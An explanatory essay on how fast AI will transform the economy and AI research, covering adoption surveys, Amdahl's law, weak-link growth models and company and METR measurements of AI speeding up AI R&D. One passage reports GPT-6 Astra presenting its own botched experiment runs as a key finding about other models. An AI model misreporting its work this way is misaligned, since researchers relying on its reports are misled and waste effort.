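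### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to cover technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, and they expect its economic effects to take decades.

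*AI as Normal Technology* separates AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. A large language model is a method, and a code editor that uses one is an application. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title, divide adoption further. Early adopters might use AI to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation comes later, when people and organisations rearrange what they do around the new tool. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation. News about AI progress mostly covers methods, but most of the economic benefit arrives with adoption and adaptation.

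Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption lags furthest behind invention, by decades, in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors already suspected. After this experience, hospitals are right to be slow to adopt the next tool, even if it is a good one.

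People who make this case also cite the history of electricity. Factories got little benefit from it for nearly 40 years, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor changed very little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also required new ways of organising and training workers.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI like past technologies. That is a fair point, but it does not refute the reasons to expect delay. People would still be cautious about dangerous mistakes even if AI were unlike anything before it. The comparison with electricity is easier to challenge. A motor could not rearrange a factory, but an AI system that reads the same emails and uses the same software as an employee might require much less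 reorganization of the workplace, and might do some of it itself.

### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), as they launched a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than the speed of AI progress does.

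Kapoor and his co-authors chart the debate by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between AI and its effects. They put themselves in the corner for people who take both seriously, where they think there are too few people. Amodei's compressed century falls in the corner for people who take only the potential seriously. In the opposite corner are those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

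Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people say superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that the obstacle is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct but incomplete. They ask whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

This makes the 2026 position more flexible than the original essay. If people can reform slow institutions, change need not take several decades, and the disagreement with Amodei, who also thinks that trials could be much faster, is partly about how quickly reform can happen. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* is more pessimistic. It argues that people who predict a very fast transformation of society are in effect imagining that the entire economy improves itself without any physical or human constraints.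 Even with much better robots, removing people from the whole loop would take time, and a vague appeal to competitive pressure doesn't show otherwise.

### What adoption surveys can show

The 2025 essay cited a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Use has grown since then, but much is still light. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*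 (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

The McKinsey result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that better models will transform the economy at once, because the models improved a great deal while the share stayed the same. But the survey doesn't capture the size of the effect, so a company whose profits rose by 1 per cent because of AI last year and by 10 per cent this year answers yes both times. If the Census figure counts businesses equally, it has a different weakness, because a bakery then affects it as much as a carmaker.

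These surveys are evidence about how long new capabilities take to change ordinary work, but they don't measure the pace of discovery. The handful of companies that do most of the leading AI research could make ten years of progress in one while the proportion of bakeries using AI hardly changed. Mathematicians could prove a century's worth of theorems while most employees never opened a chatbot. The surveys therefore count against a sudden economic transformation much more than against an intelligence explosion or fast progress in the more theoretical sciences.

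### Why the last tenth matters so much

Suppose a research project takes ten months, eight of them spent on reading, programming, analysis and writing. If AI did all of that instantly, the other two months would remain, so the project would be only five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove nine of the ten months.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the elapsed time becomes *m* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

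speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/m).

| Share of elapsed time that AI affects | Speed-up if AI does that part 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI faster soon stops helping much. If AI speeds up tasks that take 80 per cent of a project's time, going from a hundredfold gain on those tasks to an infinite one only raises the project's overall speed-up from 4.8 times to 5. Extending AI to more of the project helps far more, especially near the end. Going from 90 to 99 per cent of the project's time adds more to the overall speed-up than going from 0 to 90 per cent.

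The formula should be applied to the share of elapsed time, not to the share of research tasks or working hours, even if a company reports that AI does 90 per cent of either. If scientists spend most of their hours at their desks while cells grow in an incubator, automating the desk work may not produce the result any sooner.

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies, and call the slow tasks weak links. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production as a set of tasks that can only partly replace one another. It concludes that growth may be limited less by what people do well than by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, an economy with unlimited software would still need someone to lay bricks and look after patients.

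In one simple version, *p* is the share of today's costs that goes on the tasks AI takes over. *X* is how much of those tasks gets done, and *Z* is how much of everything else gets done, both measured so that they equal 1 today. Output compared with today is

Y = 1 ÷ (p/X + (1 − p)/Z).

If AI makes *X* unlimited while *Z* stays at 1, output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − p). An unlimited supply of something that makes up 2 per cent of costs would therefore raise output by only about 2 per cent. If AI took over 80 per cent of the economy in this way, output would rise fivefold, the same increase as in the speed of the research project.

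However, an economy, unlike a single project, can ease its bottlenecks by moving workers to them. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, *Z* would also rise fivefold, and output would be 25 times as high. But extra scientists can't make cells in an incubator grow faster. Weak links therefore limit the economy most when the remaining tasks need scarce skills or fixed amounts of time.

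In a recent paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure the effect by fitting a model of this kind to the history of automation in the United States. Growth accelerates in their model, but very slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. These gains are far smaller than a century of progress in a decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would raise the level of technology about 3.5-fold.

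Much of this difference comes from the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their assumption on the past, when machines took over tasks gradually. That pattern would break if AI systems could do nearly all research and office work within a few years. The weak-link argument also holds only if at least one essential task stays slow. Aghion and his co-authors found that growth could explode in their model if machines did everything, including the search for new ideas.

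### When a slow step can be made faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people would run more experiments in parallel, choose them better and replace some with simulations. Economic incentives give good reason to expect this. If a project takes eight months of thinking and two months of waiting, halving the wait shortens the project by a tenth. Once the thinking takes only a day, halving the wait shortens the project by nearly half, so people will pay far more to do it. Waiting times in past research may therefore be longer than they would be with abundant AI researchers.

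How far this can go depends on why a step is slow. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) writes from experience of making consumer hardware, where suppliers send the wrong part or a device fails after 20 minutes for no obvious reason. He mentions a three-week wait for parts to come from China by boat and a three-month wait for a chip to be made. AI can't speed up the boat, but companies ship by sea to save money, and one in a hurry can pay for air freight. The chip takes three months because the factory has to carry out a long series of steps, and paying more won't cut that to three days.

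Running projects in parallel speeds up research when the projects don't depend on one another. Suppose trials of a certain kind take five years. Starting 100 of them a year instead of 10 will eventually produce ten times as many results a year. That is a tenfold speed-up by the usual measure of progress, even though no patient gets a particular drug any sooner. But if each trial has to build on the one before, extra laboratories can't speed up the sequence, and a decade has room for only two trials, compared with 20 in a century.

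A new design can sometimes remove a step. For example, a good enough simulation might show whether a drug is toxic without a long trial. But someone first has to show that the simulation is reliable, probably by comparing it with the results of long trials. This suggests a delay at the start followed by a much faster pace, rather like factories before and after they reorganised around electricity. The approach is least promising for effects that are slow to appear, such as damage that a drug does after ten years.

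Some steps are slow on purpose. A public consultation gives people time to learn about a plan and object to it. An AI system that read every submission in a second would save officials time, but people would still need time to respond. Governments could shorten these periods, as they did for vaccines during the Covid pandemic, but people would give up some of that time in exchange for speed. Whether they would agree to that doesn't depend on technical ability alone.

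These replies can support the case for a tenfold speed-up in fields where most delays come from a shortage of money, staff or equipment. They are much weaker where progress depends on many slow experiments done one after another.

### Slow steps inside the AI companies

The same reasoning applies to AI research itself, so slow steps could limit the intelligence explosion as well as its effects on the outside world. Responding to a chart of how much of Anthropic's work AI now does, Narayanan warned that delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are four different things, none of which is yet recursive self-improvement.

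He takes software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes practically all the code on many teams, but they release new software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI research to go the same way, even if AI ends up doing every task that people can specify. People would then do the essential work between those tasks that is hard to write down. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it lets people oversee the process, and he suggests that regulators focus on any attempt to automate the process fully.

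Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has by most measures slowed down. AI could make this worse if researchers using similar models come up with similar ideas. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likewise argues that as AI companies put more computing and AI agents onto a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated. He expects momentous changes within a few years but thinks that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

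The most detailed argument against a runaway intelligence explosion comes from Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is otherwise optimistic about technology and foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, and accepts that it is already superhuman in narrow areas. But he argues that real research is much harder than the tests used to track AI progress, and that actual progress does not match the forecast in *AI 2027*.

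*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sums up the rest of the case. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the last, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing. Naam adds that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing, because ideas get harder to find. He also sees no sign yet of runaway acceleration. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would change this dramatically.

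Naam's central estimate is that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop has a strength of 1 when each improvement leads to another of equal size, his estimate puts the present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an initial improvement of 10 per cent leads to a further 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent and so on, for a total of 12.5 per cent. AI is helping to improve AI in this example, but the effect soon dies away.

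Naam bases the figure on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who also conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, but find that it seems to be getting stronger. That trend matters because a gap of five to ten times closes after only 2.3 to 3.3 doublings. The estimate also describes companies in which people still do an important part of the research, so it doesn't directly contradict the estimates of *r* by Chan and colleagues, which describe what would happen once AI did all of it. If the last few human tasks limit overall progress, the loop could stay weak until shortly before full automation and then strengthen quickly.

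Others have challenged parts of Naam's case. OpenAI's later figures, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), can be read as supporting either side. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, but they still failed at most of them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, agree with Naam that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. But they find that AI progress has accelerated, whereas Naam had said he saw no runaway acceleration.

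*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report on progress at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic had made about two years of progress on benchmarks in one year, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, a doubling of the pace is compatible with a self-improvement loop that never runs away.

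The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has gone furthest in the other direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that a few months earlier he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics in the ways that matter, because in both, AI systems can check their answers, practise thousands of times and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He does not dismiss the other side, and recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he spent a year and a half arguing that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive.

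His analogy is strongest for work such as making a program run faster, where a computer can score each attempt within minutes. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Newer systems could soon overcome these failures, so Narayanan leaves them out of his argument. Even so, a company may need months of experiments to find out whether a research direction was any good.

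## How much AI already speeds up AI research

By late 2026, the leading AI companies and two independent research groups, METR and Epoch AI, had published many figures on how AI affects AI research. The reported gains range from less than twofold to more than fiftyfold. Much of this variation arises because the figures measure four different things: the tasks AI can do in a test, the work researchers give it, the human labour it saves, and the pace at which AI improves. Only the pace of improvement is a speed-up in the sense of years of progress per calendar year, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

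### What AI can do in tests

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI ability. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks that take from minutes to many hours. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. A system with a four-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may need only minutes for the ones it completes.

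According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A model released a year later reached an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR acknowledged in a February 2026 progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so its staff had to make longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the earlier trend.

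At that rate the horizon becomes ten times longer in a year. The shorter doubling time means that progress on this scale has become nearly twice as fast. The tenfold growth is not a tenfold speed-up, because the horizon would grow tenfold every year even if progress continued at a constant pace.

In a narrower test, Anthropic asks each new model to make some code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for real training runs, so a comparable gain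 there is unlikely.

The problem in a more open-ended test was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of running time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is a large part of the difficulty of research. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

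Anthropic has also tried to test judgement directly. Its staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. AI can often correct a researcher's mistakes, but it does not yet match the choices researchers make when they are on the right track.

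Epoch AI, which is outside the companies, got similar results when it tested models on its own staff's work. Its employees grade the output by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that they could hand the task over to the model. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

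The errors can be serious. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A researcher who accepted that result could waste weeks on it. However, the test is biased against AI because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them. For example, it dropped a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts in one try most of the time.

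### The work researchers give it

Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 Anthropic put the share at more than 80 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the company counts only lines it can trace to Claude and its records have gaps. Other programs generated some of the remaining lines. But every line counts equally, whether it is part of a new training method or a routine test, and the person directing Claude may have worked out the difficult part.

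A newer Anthropic measure covers research and development as a whole. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person, so that thousands of trivial jobs don't dominate the total. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

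If Claude did all of the 26 per cent without taking up any human time, and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law implies that the staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude does help with the rest, but supervising it also takes time.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the rate doubled from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI, which adds that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

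Success also varies greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring requires an agent to notice and diagnose problems, while serving code has to work inside a large, fast-changing system, where one mistake can undo the rest of the work.

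Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks to AI agents, spends half an hour on each to explain it and check the result, and has to redo every failure from scratch. The tasks would take 30 hours by hand. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher still spends about 28 hours on them. At 46 per cent the total falls to about 21 hours, and at 79 per cent to about 11. Doubling the success rate can therefore turn an agent that saves almost no time into a useful assistant, which may help explain why usage has risen so quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 worth in October.

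These sums measure what goes into research. The Rundown AI notes that the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, but a day spent on a bad idea counts as much as one that leads to a discovery. Some researchers complained to OpenAI about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop".

### How much labour it saves

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. At OpenAI, the median respondent among 101 people said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size and the alternative is no agents, this implies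 that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The two results differ by more than a factor of two, although the respondents do similar jobs with similar tools.

There is good reason to distrust self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source software developers could use AI on each task. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, partly because they had little experience with AI tools. The result is almost no guide to the effect of the much better systems of late 2026, but it shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

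METR could not simply repeat the trial with better AI, because developers had become too unwilling to work without it. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI helps them. It would also bias any trial, since the developers AI helps most would be the most likely to refuse to take part.

One way around this is to give everyone AI and vary how good it is. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment doesn't rely on self-report, and it shows that a newer model can save a lot of labour compared with an older one. But it was a pilot on a single task, and AI does especially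 well on tasks like this one that have a clear score.

Saving time on a task is worth less if nobody would have done the task otherwise. In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that 27 per cent of the work its staff did with Claude would not have been done without it, including extra tools and exploratory projects. If Claude cuts a ten-hour job to one hour, the researcher gains nine hours only if the job was necessary. An optional dashboard takes an hour the researcher would not otherwise have spent, and the gain is whatever the dashboard is worth.

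### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa has tried to estimate by how much, using a model. He presents the model as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree about it.

Researchers also have to think, read, discuss and interpret results. Let β be the share of their time that went on coding before AI (a different β from the one for the rising difficulty of research), and let M be the factor by which the amount of code has risen. In the standard economic model that Kwa uses, known as Cobb–Douglas, if their other work stays the same, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

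U = M^β.

Kwa takes β to be about a half, so eight times as much code gives U = √8, or about 2.8. Each doubling of the code raises the value of the research by only 41 per cent, because the research also depends on thinking that has not sped up.

The answer depends less than one might expect on how well code can substitute for other work. If it were a very poor substitute, extra code would soon be useless and researchers would stop writing it. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could never have more than doubled their code. They produced eight times as much, so Kwa infers that much of it is useful. This reasoning assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, and he admits that some may write code with AI because it is fun.

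The extra code may also be worth less per line. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the tasks they completed. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the true increase in code output is about 4.4 times. In Kwa's more detailed model, where AI speeds up unimportant code the most, a researcher's output then roughly doubles. His final estimate is an increase of about 2.5 times, which allows for all this and for the possibility that AI helps with other work too.

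Even a researcher who produces 2.5 times as much does not make AI improve 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute for experiments, which a faster researcher does not create. Estimates differ widely on how much faster people would have to work to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight and Anthropic's own estimate as implying about 40. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives 3.5. If every doubling of labour speed raises the pace by the same proportion, these estimates imply the following:

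| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace of AI progress | Pace if researchers are 2.5 times as fast | Pace if they are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | About 40 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with progress that is only 20 per cent faster or 70 per cent faster. Redwood Research reasonably finds Anthropic's figure hard to believe, because it implies that researchers working 40 times as fast would make only twice as much progress with the same chips. But nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, and productivity data alone cannot show how fast AI is improving.

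### Whether AI progress has actually sped up

Measuring the models themselves is a better way to tell whether AI research has become faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Steady progress on this index looks like a straight line, so if research has sped up, the line should have bent upward.

AI progress has sped up, but the first acceleration came too early for AI to have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best AI capability score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. At that time, Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought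 a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

For that analysis, Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. One was hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date. On the time horizon, the index and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so it isn't possible to tell from the data which kind of growth is under way. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The acceleration may therefore be strongest in work that computers can score automatically, which developers have targeted in training.

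A second bend, in late 2025, is more plausibly due to AI. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that found Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined private data on models, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

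METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, and that AI multiplied that pace by roughly 1.6. The 1.6 figure falls within the range of the estimates in the table, which is mildly reassuring, though Kwa also works at METR. AI's true effect could be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using it during the earlier period.

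The evidence that AI was the cause is still indirect. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had no AI. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions.

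The estimated acceleration also depends on where an analyst places the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's calculation from spring 2026. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose 4.28-fold. The second figure is weak evidence of a lasting change of pace because it depends largely on a single large jump from one very good model, Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6.

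When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Epoch's public scores also suggest a modest change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 by the following October, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about 13 points a year, well below the 28.8 that Anthropic calculated on its own version of the index. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ and the 2025 score is uncertain by several points, but it gives no sign that the best public models as a group have begun to improve twice as fast.

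In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace as a warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

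### When the companies expect to automate the rest

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal was less demanding than it sounds, because a system can meet this definition without completing such tasks reliably. The month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents completed only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

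Others expect full automation sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The pace has doubled once, but it may not keep doubling.

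The time horizon allows a rough check on the 2028 goal. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach nearly 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks, by March 2028. A system that could complete half of all fifteen-week research projects would transform an AI company. However, these would be projects with checkable answers, and much of a senior researcher's work is deciding which projects are worth that much time.

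According to OpenAI's data, researchers have handed over little of that decision. In the company's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, even though their use had grown in every category of research. That may be starting to change. In the next report, OpenAI's researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

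## Whether better AI can outrun the rising difficulty of research

If AI systems begin to supply the ideas behind the next model as well as its code, AI progress may speed up further. But while each advance makes AI a better researcher, it also uses up an idea that was probably easier to find than those that remain. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that research gets harder as a field matures, but they disagree about how fast, which is measured by the return to research effort, r. Once AI does all AI research, AI progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

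### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher produces. If an industry triples its researchers and still grows at the same rate, their productivity has fallen by two-thirds. To count researchers consistently, the economists divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

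Computer chips are an example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. But by 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up that pace. Research productivity fell about 18-fold in 43 years, halving roughly once a decade.

Bloom and colleagues found declines in research productivity everywhere they looked. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad collects similar cases from other work. He reports that US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on farm research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

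These figures show that research gets harder, but not that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r, the number of output doublings per doubling of effort, was about 5 for chips. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite falling research productivity. Progress didn't accelerate because people did the research, and companies could hire them only so fast.

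For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse use estimates from the same economists that give a ratio of only about 0.3. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is more than fifteen times as high for chips. The chip figure is somewhat too high to compare with AI software because, as Chan and colleagues point out, research spending covers equipment as well as labour, and a software loop would have to run on a fixed stock of chips.

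### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

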